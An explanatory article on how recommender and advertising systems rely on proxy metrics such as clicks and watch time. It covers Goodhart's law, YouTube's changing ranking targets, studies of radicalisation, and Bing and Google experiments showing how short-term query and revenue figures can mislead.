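# Relying on One Metric or One Dataset in Recommender and Advertising Systems

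## Goals, stand-in measures and logged data

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as videos, news articles, songs, products or friends' posts, for a particular person, usually without that person typing a search. In an advertising system, an advertiser supplies an advert and describes an audience, and the platform picks which members of that audience will see it. Both systems estimate how each person will respond to each item and put the most promising items first.

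Somebody has to decide beforehand which responses count. The goal of a system is what its owners and users want from it, for instance that viewers find videos they are glad to have watched. Servers can't record whether viewers are glad, so engineers tune the system to a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Clicks are the classic proxy. A proxy and a goal can rise together for years and then stop moving together, and the people running the system may be slow to notice because the figures they monitor measure the proxy.

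### From candidates to a ranked list

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, which makes it a convenient example of how a large recommender works. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced what happens when a user opens that feed. The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others chosen by models of the user's interests. Machine-learning models then rank the candidates by predicting how the user will respond to each one. Filters before and after the ranking remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that carry a safety flag. Finally, the system mixes the remaining posts with adverts. This picture is incomplete because, by Bekavac and Mayer's count, the running system depends in 13 places on a model, list or setting that X did not release.

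Other services differ in detail. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), Stray, Halevy and colleagues, a group from universities, platforms and broadcasters, write that the pool usually contains a few hundred to a few thousand candidates. They add that many services re-rank the leading items by comparing them with one another, so that a single topic or source does not fill the list.

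Ranking requires one number per item. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write X's score as a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one response, such as a like or a reply, and each w is a weight that the platform sets. In the version that X released in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. If a user has a 2% chance of replying to a post, a 1% chance of reposting it and a 10% chance of liking it, the post scores 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33 on those three responses. A post with the same chance of a repost but no chance of a reply would need a 64% chance of a like to match that score. X has since changed the weights (a reply has a weight of 5.0 in the set it published in August 2026), but it still adds the terms together.

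Li and Gao point out that the probabilities in this sum are forecasts, which can be right or wrong, while the weights are the platform's judgement of what each response is worth. Better forecasting does not correct a poor judgement. A service that ranks by clicks alone gives clicks a weight of one and every other response a weight of zero.

After people see the list, the system records what it showed them and what they did. Engineers use these records, called logged data, to train the next version of the prediction model. Most platforms collect traces of behaviour, such as purchases and viewing time, rather than explicit ratings. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) reports that engineers therefore typically train the model to predict click-through rate or to estimate an item's usefulness from these traces. The log holds responses only to items the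 system showed, so if a reader never saw an article, the missing click is not evidence that the reader would not have wanted it.

Before adopting a new version, engineers usually run an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance, so a large enough difference in results can be attributed to the change. Engineers still need a measure to compare the versions, so they may use a proxy twice, first as the quantity the model learns to predict and then as the measure for choosing between models.

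### Why clicks became the default

An impression is one showing of an item or advert to one person. Click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions, so 5 clicks on 100 impressions give a rate of 5%, an example from Google's help page *Clickthrough rate (CTR)*. The industry uses "engagement" to mean a wider set of recorded actions that includes clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. Stray and colleagues point out that platforms pick these behaviours because they think the behaviours go along with value to the user, the platform or another party.

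Servers logged each click on a web banner as it happened, whereas the audience for a television commercial had to be estimated, and the trade publication PPC Land traces the click's standing in advertising to that difference. Quantity also matters, and Stray and colleagues reckon that behavioural signals outnumber survey answers and paid human ratings by many orders of magnitude.

According to the blog post *Optimizing things*, written from experience of building recommenders, a company wants a working measure that correlates with its ultimate aim, separates one version from another in a test, arrives quickly and contains little noise. These requirements conflict. The number of users who return after two months is close to the aim, but it takes two months to collect and barely changes when engineers alter one feature, whereas clicks arrive within seconds. The post recommends a more biased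 measure where it gives faster or more plentiful results, which is defensible as long as somebody keeps checking that the measure correlates with the aim.

Platforms also have a financial incentive to pursue clicks. They sell many adverts by the click, so the expected income from showing one of these adverts is the price per click multiplied by the probability of a click. At 50 cents a click, an advert that draws 50 clicks per 1,000 impressions earns the platform $25, and one that draws 30 earns $15. Google uses click-through rate when estimating an advert's future clicks, and this estimate is one component of Ad Rank, the score that helps determine whether and where the advert appears.

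Google also describes a high click-through rate as a good sign that users find an advert helpful and relevant. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) disputes that kind of inference, since people also click on an item to find out what it is, reply to it because it made them angry, or watch out of temptation. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that a model that learns from behaviour will be biased towards quick emotional reactions, because they are more frequent and more predictable than considered ones. The argument is theoretical, and how much this bias matters will vary between services.

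### Two articles

A small invented example shows how far clicks and satisfaction can diverge. A news service shows two articles 1,000 times each.

| Per 1,000 impressions | Article A | Article B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 80 | 50 |
| Share of readers satisfied | 10% | 80% |
| Satisfied readers | 8 | 40 |
| Dissatisfied readers | 72 | 10 |

Ranking by clicks puts A first, although A satisfies 8 readers per 1,000 impressions and B satisfies 40. This can happen even if the model predicts both click-through rates, 8% and 5%, exactly. Giving 100,000 impressions to A instead of B raises clicks from 5,000 to 8,000 but lowers the number of satisfied readers from 4,000 to 800. An A/B test that counted clicks would correctly show a 60% increase in clicks.

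More logged data of the same sort would not help either, because the log records the 80 and 50 clicks but not the 8 and 40 that led to satisfaction. The service also needs the probability of satisfaction given a click. Multiplying this by the probability of a click gives 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.008 for A and 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 for B, so B now ranks above A.

That second probability takes many impressions to estimate. Suppose that one reader in a hundred answers a survey. The service collects 100 clicks on A in 1,250 impressions, but it needs 125,000 impressions to collect 100 survey answers. Stray and colleagues describe a common compromise, in which engineers train a model on the few available answers and use it to predict what everybody else would have answered.

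The example also assumes that the goal is to satisfy readers. A publisher who earns money on every visit might prefer A, and then the dispute is as much about whose goal the system serves as about how to measure that goal.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law concerns what happens to a measure after people begin to use it to guide decisions, whereas Article A was a poor choice before anyone had tried to win clicks. In a 1975 paper on monetary management, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the effect into four mechanisms: regressional,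 extremal, causal and adversarial.

Selection alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant write the proxy M as the goal G plus random noise, so choosing items with a high M favors both high G and lucky noise. Suppose an article's click-through rate reflects its usefulness plus luck (a striking photograph, a quiet news day), and the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If an article's click-through rate is six points above average, then on average three of those points come from usefulness and three from luck. The article is still a better pick than one chosen at random, but on average it is less useful than its click-through rate suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this loss as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

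The shape of the noise determines whether harder selection brings a smaller gain than expected or makes results worse. With normally distributed noise, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds only a very weak form of the law. But if extreme values of the noise are common enough (the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), then among the top-scoring items a higher score goes with a lower value. For a news service, this would mean that a few headlines draw enormous numbers of clicks for reasons unrelated to usefulness and fill the top of the list, where most people look.

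Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship found over a measure's ordinary range fails at extreme values. For example, an engineer might study ordinary headlines with click-through rates of 2% to 6%, find that more clicks go with happier readers, and build a ranking on that relationship. The ranking then favours headlines with rates of 15% or 20%. These may be a different kind of content, such as headlines that conceal their subject or links that people tap by accident, and the relationship does not hold for them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

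In causal Goodhart, the operator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, useful articles tend to attract clicks, so an editor doubles the size of every headline to get more clicks. Clicks go up, but the articles are no more useful than before. Manheim and Garrabrant give a similar example of a teacher who changes the marks on a test, which raises the marks without teaching the pupils anything.

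Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with their own aims. Facebook encountered it with clickbait, headlines that urge people to click but tell them little about what they will find. These posts got many clicks, so the News Feed showed them to more people and placed them higher, as *News Feed FYI* (2014), by the Facebook employees El-Arini and Tang, explains. But in 80% of cases, users the company surveyed preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read on, though the post gives no sample size. Facebook responded by looking at whether people came straight back after clicking, and at how many went on to like, comment on or share the story. These signals are closer to satisfaction than clicks are, but they are still proxies, and publishers can learn to pad articles so that readers stay longer as easily as they can learn to write clickbait.

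Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together, and an engineer looking at a disappointing feed may struggle to tell them apart. The distinction still matters in practice. An A/B test will expose the editor's mistake with the large headlines if it measures something closer to the goal than clicks. A two-week test offers much less protection against publishers, who may take months to adapt to a new ranking rule.

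### Two meanings of monoculture

In farming, a monoculture is a single crop grown over a wide area, which a single disease can destroy. In recommender and advertising systems, the word means relying on one metric, dataset or model when several are available. It covers two situations that need different remedies.

A single service may tune everything to one measure, such as a news app that trains on clicks, ranks by clicks and judges its experiments by clicks. Its errors reach all of its users, but a rival app that uses a different measure need not repeat them, and the first app can reduce them by adding a second measure.

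Academic writers more often use "monoculture" to mean many organisations sharing a model or a dataset. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, apply the term to many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They prove that when two employers compete to hire, a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring even if it is more accurate than either employer's own judgement. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the definition to systems that share components, such as training data. They worry about "outcome homogenization", in which the same people get a bad result from every organisation they deal with. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. All three will wrongly reject one applicant in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they use identical software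 and criteria.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think this worry proves less than it seems. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm, since an applicant whom one employer passes over may be the best remaining candidate for the next. Their reply works for hiring because a person who takes a job leaves the pool. It applies poorly to recommenders because an article at the top of one feed remains available to every other feed. Services that share a model could all fill their top places with the same few articles, which would reduce the number of publishers that anyone sees.

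### Two meanings of bias

"Bias" can mean that an estimate errs in a consistent direction, however much data of the same kind is added. De Pasquale and colleagues identify an item's position as one source, because people attend more to items near the top of a list regardless of relevance. If an article would draw clicks from 8% of people in first place but 3% in fifth, a service that has only shown it in first place will overestimate its appeal by a wide margin.

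"Bias" can also mean unequal results for groups of people, as when one group sees a job advert more often than another or gets worse recommendations. De Pasquale and colleagues separate the two meanings more carefully than is common in the literature, using "bias" only for errors and distortions and "fairness" for the question of how people want a system to behave.

Inaccurate measurement and unfair distribution of attention can each occur without the other. A position effect may inflate everyone's figures alike. De Pasquale and colleagues stress that even perfectly accurate scores do not guarantee a fair distribution of attention, because ranking turns small differences in score into large differences in visibility. If the true click rates are 5.1% for songs by one group of musicians and 5.0% for songs by another, ranking by accurate scores gives the first group every top place.

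A distorted estimate can itself cause unequal treatment. Stray and colleagues give the example of using time spent on an article as a proxy for satisfaction. If older people read more slowly, the measure overstates their satisfaction relative to younger readers, and a team that relied on it alone could wrongly believe it was serving older readers well.

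## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to viewer surveys

YouTube has changed the target of its recommendations twice since 2011, first from views to watch time and then to a mix of measures that includes viewers' ratings. In a 2021 YouTube blog post, the engineering director Cristos Goodrow wrote that the first system, in 2008, ranked videos by popularity and put them on a single "Trending" page. Few people watched videos from that page, and most viewing began with a search or a link from another site.

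When Goodrow took over search and recommendation in early 2011, his team valued views above everything else. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), based on an interview with him, reports that views surged after engineers trained the system to maximise clicks, but that people often hopped from one video to the next without finishing any. Someone searching for footage of a recent fight might see a thumbnail of a punch and a title about a knockout, then click and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. A user who opened three such videos before finding the footage added four views to the total, whereas a good first recommendation would have added one.

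Some people made a living from these videos. After YouTube changed the target, one creator told Goodrow that he had quit his job to make them and could no longer pay his mortgage.

### Watch time

On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in what it recommended, and views fell by about 20% in one day. Goodrow told Business Insider that as many people visited as before and that total viewing time rose. YouTube would have rejected the change if it had judged it by an A/B test that counted only views.

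In a 2012 post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that its old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks even if viewers then abandoned them. The new one favoured videos that lengthened the whole visit, including whatever the viewer watched afterwards. Some creators had already responded by shortening their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share, and others by lengthening theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that both tactics could fail, because neither necessarily made the visit longer.

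The post also explained the new target: "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier". Longer visits also brought in more advertising revenue, so the company had little financial reason to doubt that inference.

### Predicting what viewers would say

Goodrow later wrote that not all watch time is equal, citing his own late nights spent watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports, citing a spokeswoman, that YouTube changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauges from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

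The survey asks a viewer to rate a video from one to five stars. YouTube counts the time spent on that video as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. Most viewers never answer, so a model predicts the missing ratings, which is the compromise that Stray and colleagues describe. Engineers test the model by comparing its predictions with answers they kept out of its training.

Such predictions can change the order of a list. Suppose a viewer is likely to watch all of a 20-minute video but has only a 30% chance of rating it four or five, while a 10-minute video has an 80% chance. The first offers 20 minutes of watch time and the second 10, but the expected valued watch time is 6 minutes for the first and 8 for the second. (YouTube has not published a formula, so this calculation only illustrates the principle.)

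The held-back answers used to check the model also come from the kind of people who answer surveys, so the check can miss bias in who responds. If half of all viewers are satisfied, and 2% of the satisfied viewers respond but only 1% of the others do, two thirds of the answers will be favourable. The same will be true of the held-back answers, so the model will appear accurate while overstating satisfaction among viewers as a whole. YouTube does not say in its post whether it corrects for this.

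A rating also measures only whether the person who watched the video liked it. YouTube concedes that a viewer may be very satisfied by a video claiming the Earth is flat. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that the five latest videos from Red Ice TV, a channel critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Groups of users can also distort ratings by organising to mark a video down.

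In January 2019 YouTube therefore added a judgement that does not depend on viewers. It announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting phony miracle cures. The company said these made up less than 1% of the videos on the site. Human evaluators rate a sample of videos, and a model trained on their ratings scores the rest, much as the survey model does for satisfaction. Viewers can still find the demoted videos by searching, and a channel's subscribers may still see them recommended. According to YouTube, the time US viewers spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

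In 2026 YouTube's help pages list two goals for the system: to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". Another help page describes surveys as a way to understand "satisfaction, not just watch time", although the homepage still relies mainly on watch history. Todd Beaupré, who leads growth and discovery at YouTube, said in September 2026 that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value". OutlierKit, a firm that sells software to video creators, quotes the remark in its log *YouTube Algorithm Updates 2026* (2026).

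YouTube does not publish the weights it gives these signals, so outsiders cannot tell which counts for more when a viewer is likely to watch a video for a long time but rate it poorly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued while Susan Wojcicki was YouTube's chief executive that the company continued to put engagement ahead of well-being. It cited a 2019 paper in which Google engineers described a ranking model with several objectives.

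### Why a longer visit can be worth less

A platform that cares only about its users can still be wrong to infer, as YouTube did in 2012, that more viewing means happier viewers. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

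Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and takes the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. The user watches a sequence of items, and four quantities describe the visit:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
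- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. In the second phase the user would like to leave but stays for as long as each item appeals to the impulsive self. That adds p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) items on average. These items bring the reflective self nothing, and each costs the user W in lost time. The expected length of the visit, T, and its expected net value, U, are therefore:

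T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

U = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If U would be negative, the reflective self does not open the site at all, and both T and U are zero.

The two formulas show that a longer visit can be better or worse for the user, depending on what made it longer. Each additional item adds one to T in either case. If the platform raises only q, each additional item also adds v − W to U, so longer visits mean happier users, but if it raises only p, each one subtracts W from U.

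If W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8, the user wants five items on average and gains one unit from each.

| Moreishness, p | Unwanted items | Length of visit, T | Net value, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none, since the user stays away | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who sees only the third column will keep making the content more moreish until visits reach ten items, when they are worth nothing to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the platform changes only p, the setting that produces the longest visits gives the user zero value. If the engineer goes one step further, the user quits "cold turkey", so the first warning comes after a long run of good figures.

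The engineer could also have reached eight items by raising q to 0.875 with p at zero, and that visit would be worth 8 instead of 2. An A/B test that measured visit length would show no difference between the two versions.

Gripping videos may also be better ones, so appeal to impulse isn't always harmful. Suppose that an item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, and the other figures stay the same. The user does best when p is about 0.55, where a visit lasts 6.2 items and is worth 6.5. Up to that point, longer visits are worth more. Visits are longest, at about 14.5 items, when p is about 0.90, but by then their value has again fallen to zero. A team could find early on that longer visits went with happier users, then keep lengthening visits well past the point where this stopped being true.

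For simplicity, the model treats the items as independent draws and assumes that users can judge in advance what an average visit is worth to them. It proves that the value of visits cannot be determined from their length alone, but it does not estimate how much of YouTube's watch time is unwanted. Participants in a Mozilla study did describe watching "guilty pleasures" and clickbait that they did not want recommended again, which suggests that p is above zero for some people.

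### What it costs a user to steer the system

Users can also try to influence what the system recommends by refusing items they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the two-selves model to determine when this is worth the effort. In this version, the reflective self decides whether to start an item, the impulsive self determines how long the user stays with it, and the system uses each acceptance or refusal to infer what kind of user it is serving.

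In one of Shirali's examples, a person plays music while working. Calm music is worth more to this listener during working hours, but they listen for longer to songs by a favourite singer, so a system that maximises listening time favours those songs. The listener can change this only by refusing them, giving up some enjoyment each time.

Suppose a listener gets reward b from the calm music and a smaller reward a from the singer. If enough other listeners really do prefer the singer, refusing the singer benefits only a listener who plans more than b/(b − a) recommendations ahead. With b = 10 and a = 8, the threshold is 5, because the listener loses 8 by refusing, then gains an extra 2 on each later recommendation and breaks even after four of them. With a = 9, the threshold is 10. A listener who plans less far ahead accepts the singer every time, and the system keeps playing the singer.

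A button that signals lack of interest lowers the threshold, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. Let c be that nuisance, and let r be the time the listener spends on the calm music divided by the time spent on the singer. If c is small enough, the threshold becomes (b − ra + c)/(b − a). With b = 10, a = 8, r = 0.5 and c = 1, it falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. The listener can now show lack of interest by pressing the button and no longer has to refuse every tempting song.

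YouTube has such a button, marked "Not interested", but the benefit in Shirali's model depends on users knowing about the signal and on the system responding to it. In a survey of 300 adult users in the US, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) found that 44% did not know the button existed. Those who did know rated its effectiveness 3.42 out of 5. OutlierKit reports that YouTube removed the dislike button from Shorts, its feed of short vertical videos, in June 2026 and said it would rely on "Not interested" and "Don't recommend this channel" instead.

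### Extreme videos

A much more serious charge against YouTube is that its pursuit of watch time turned people into extremists. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Tufekci argued that the system recommended increasingly extreme videos, so that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons and videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants. The charge is true only if the system sends extreme videos to people who were not looking for them and watching the videos changes what those people think.

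*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro et al., 2019) provided early, suggestive evidence on the first point. It covered 349 channels and nearly 6 million commenters, and used channels of the alt-right, a white nationalist movement, as a stand-in for extreme content. People who commented on milder fringe channels were more likely to comment on alt-right channels later, and YouTube's recommendations often led from the milder channels to the alt-right ones. However, the study found no recommendations leading directly from mainstream news to the alt-right, and comment histories can't separate the effect of recommendations from changes in the commenters' own interests.

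In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used better data. They recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020, including the recommendations YouTube showed them. Only 6% of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. About 85% of extremist-channel views came from people who already subscribed to at least one such channel. These viewers also tended to have scored high on hostility towards women in a survey two years earlier.

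Chen and colleagues then counted "rabbit hole" events, in which someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. These events made up 0.01% of video visits, and 3% of participants had at least one.

Links from outside YouTube, including search engines and other social media, led to 47% of views of extremist channels, 52% of views of "alternative" channels (a milder category whose most prominent channel was Joe Rogan's), and 42% of views of mainstream news channels. Outside links therefore matter for all kinds of video, and only somewhat more for extremist and alternative channels.

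The study began after YouTube's 2019 changes, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the susceptible viewers may have been radicalised before then. Subscriptions are also an imperfect sign of independent demand, since a recommendation may have introduced the subscriber to the channel. In 2021, Hosseinmardi and colleagues published a study of browsing data from 2016 to 2019, which partly covers the earlier period. The audience was similarly concentrated, and 36% to 41% of views of alternative and extreme videos arrived from outside the site. A similar share, 36% to 39%, came from other YouTube videos, so recommendations may have played a real part.

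Researchers can also use automated accounts and control what they watch. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) defends this method by arguing that real browsing histories mix the system's choices with the user's. A study by Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 such accounts and found that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos, but that extremity increased only slightly along a chain of recommendations.

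The best evidence on whether recommendations change minds comes from four experiments with 8,883 people, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a site resembling YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants chose up to five videos, one at a time. After each video, some participants saw two recommendations from each side of the issue, while others saw three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that did not.

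The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives who received balanced ones. The largest statistically significant effect on opinions, among moderates in one experiment, was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most effects were indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage, and sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect on opinions than sequences that did not.

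These results are strong evidence against the idea that a slanted feed quickly converts ordinary viewers. They are weaker evidence about the cases that worried Tufekci, because the average participant watched for 23 minutes and Liu and colleagues avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism for ethical reasons. The researchers also say they cannot rule out effects from months of viewing, or on a small and susceptible group.

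Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation*, surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, and obtained their YouTube histories for the months between. They compared 52 people who had become markedly more willing to support illegal or violent action for a cause with 286 whose views had stayed about the same. The first group's videos contained 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance. However, that group's exposure to angry language fell during the year, which does not fit the theory that viewers move on to ever angrier videos. The study cannot show whether the videos changed these people or whether people who were already changing chose different videos. Its analysis over time suggests that what channels produced mostly drove what people watched, although for angry language in the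 first group, each influenced the other.

None of these studies compares a system that maximises watch time with one that pursues something else, so they test only indirectly whether maximising watch time favours slanted or extreme videos. YouTube says it has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted tabloid-style videos. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, slanted recommendations lengthened viewing by 7.3 minutes in one group of moderates and shortened it by 4.9 minutes in another. On this evidence, maximising watch time would not generally favour slanted or extreme videos. It could still favour them for the few people who watch them for hours, because the system chooses videos for each viewer separately, and so few people would barely change an average over all viewers.

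## Google and Bing: when short-term search revenue misleads

Search engines make money from adverts placed near their results, and every extra search is another chance to show some. Revenue and the number of queries can therefore mislead as measures of success, because both can rise when results get worse. A person who needs three searches to find a train time has had worse service than somebody who finds it in one, but has given the company more chances to show adverts.

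*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave users in one experiment very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. Bing's executives had made its share of all searches and its revenue per search two of their main long-term goals, so by those measures the broken version looked like a great success.

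Users who could not find what they wanted searched again. They also clicked on more adverts, because the adverts now looked relevant next to the poor results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes more money at first, but then loses customers to its competitors.

### What a rise in queries can hide

To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three terms:

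queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose that the average user makes 10 visits a month with 2.0 queries each, or 20 queries in all. The results get worse, and the user now needs 2.3 queries per visit but comes back only 9.6 times. Total queries rise to about 22, an increase of 10%, while visits fall by 4%. Visits would have to fall by 13%, to 8.7 a month, before the query count dropped back to 20 and gave any hint of trouble. (These figures are invented, since Kohavi and colleagues do not say what happened to sessions during the bug.)

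The number of users is no help in judging an A/B test, because engineers decide how many people go into each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, because a fall might mean that people found their answers faster or that they gave up. Sessions per user is easier to interpret, because satisfied people tend to come back more often. Bing made it a key component of its overall evaluation criterion.

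An overall evaluation criterion is the measure, or weighted combination of measures, that a company uses to decide whether a tested change has succeeded. Kohavi and colleagues warn against any criterion that a team can easily improve by doing something plainly bad for the business, and the bug showed that queries per user and revenue per user can both be improved this way. They still want Bing to increase revenue, as long as measures such as sessions per user do not suffer. A measure that must not get worse while engineers improve another is called a guardrail metric.

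Kohavi (2013), in *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing*, describes a test of adverts with extra links to particular pages of the advertiser's site. Revenue rose, but measures of user engagement got worse, probably because the links took up more of the page. Engineers then reduced the average number of adverts per query to free some of that space. The revised version earned tens of millions of dollars more per year and left the engagement measures unchanged.

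Sessions per user is still a proxy, since people may keep returning to a mediocre search engine out of habit or because their browser opens it by default. It can also be too imprecise to reveal a small loss of visits. Kohavi and colleagues found that running an experiment for longer did not narrow the margin of error for several of Bing's key metrics.

### How people learn to ignore adverts

Anyone who looked at Bing's broken results would have seen the problem, but the harm from showing slightly too many adverts is harder to spot because it builds up over months. People who keep seeing poor adverts become less inclined to click on any of them, which Google's researchers call "ads blindness". When the adverts improve, people become more inclined to click, which is called "ads sightedness".

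*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measures this learning. The researchers compare people who see the same adverts today but saw different ones in the past. If they simply showed one group more adverts for several months and watched its click-through rate fall, they would also be measuring the immediate effect of the extra adverts, which varies with the season and with other changes to the system. Even small variations can obscure the learning, and Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for them with statistical models.

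The table gives an invented example, in clicks per 1,000 adverts, for a change that adds 10% more adverts.

| | Old number of adverts today | 10% more adverts today |
|---|---|---|
| Users accustomed to the old number | 50.0 | 48.5 |
| Users accustomed to 10% more | 46.0 | 44.6 |

The 3% fall across each row is the immediate effect, and the 8% fall down each column comes from what users have learned. A plain A/B test that ran for months would compare 50.0 with 44.6 and could not separate the two effects.

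Google obtains the left-hand column by showing both groups the old number of adverts after the experiment. Any remaining difference must come from what they saw during the experiment. This "post-period" gives reliable results, but the treatment before it can last several months.

To track the learning as it happens, Google measures the right-hand column instead. Each day it shows the extra adverts to a new random set of users from a large pool, for that day only. These users have almost always seen the old number of adverts, so comparing them with the long-exposed group isolates the learning. (Google tracks cookies, small files that identify a browser, rather than people, and one person may have several.) Across ten changes to the adverts, users' willingness to click moved to a new level and settled there, at roughly the same speed each time.

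*Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a paper from Microsoft, describes this approach as the basis of the method companies use to measure such learning. It proposes a quicker test for trends within a single experiment, but with that test, seasonal changes are more likely to look like learning.

### What the learning costs

Google's researchers write revenue as a product of six terms, which Gwern, in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, a review of experiments on advertising, quotes from their paper:

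revenue = users × tasks per user × queries per task × adverts per query × clicks per advert × cost per click

Long-run revenue is the same product, calculated after each term has settled at its new level. In the invented example, adverts per query rise by 10% and clicks per advert immediately fall by 3%. If nothing else changes, revenue rises by 6.7%, since 1.10 × 0.97 = 1.067. Once users have learned to ignore more of the adverts, clicks per advert fall by another 8%, and revenue ends up 1.8% below where it started. Anyone relying on a short A/B test would have adopted a change that loses money in the long run.

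On Google the damage appeared in clicks, and the researchers found no statistically significant learned effect on the number of users or on tasks per user. They suspected that Google's attention to advert quality explained the lack of one, and mentioned experiments on other sites where learning had affected overall use.

The full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), reports that the learning depends on the quality of the adverts people have previously seen or clicked, measured by the relevance of the adverts and the quality of the pages they link to. One company's bad advert therefore reduces later clicks on other companies' adverts. Neither the bad advert's price nor its own click-through rate reflects this effect. In 2011 Google changed its advert-ranking formula to account for this long-term effect, giving more weight to whether users were satisfied after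 clicking.

Google also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. It rolled out one of these reductions over ten weeks, adding 10% of traffic each week. Click-through rates jumped immediately because the remaining adverts were better, then kept rising as users learned that adverts were worth looking at. Gwern estimates from the published chart that the largest gain was about 20%.

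Gwern argues that this cannot be the full explanation. Halving the adverts leaves revenue unchanged only if clicks per advert double, so Gwern infers that people must have searched more, perhaps by 50% to 70%. That inference is weak because the 20% gain comes from one reduction, whereas the 50% cut is the total of several. Gwern also assumes a constant cost per click, but advertisers may pay more when there are fewer adverts to buy. Google's researchers estimated that long-run revenue would rise but did not publish the amount, so outsiders cannot check how much money the cut made or lost.

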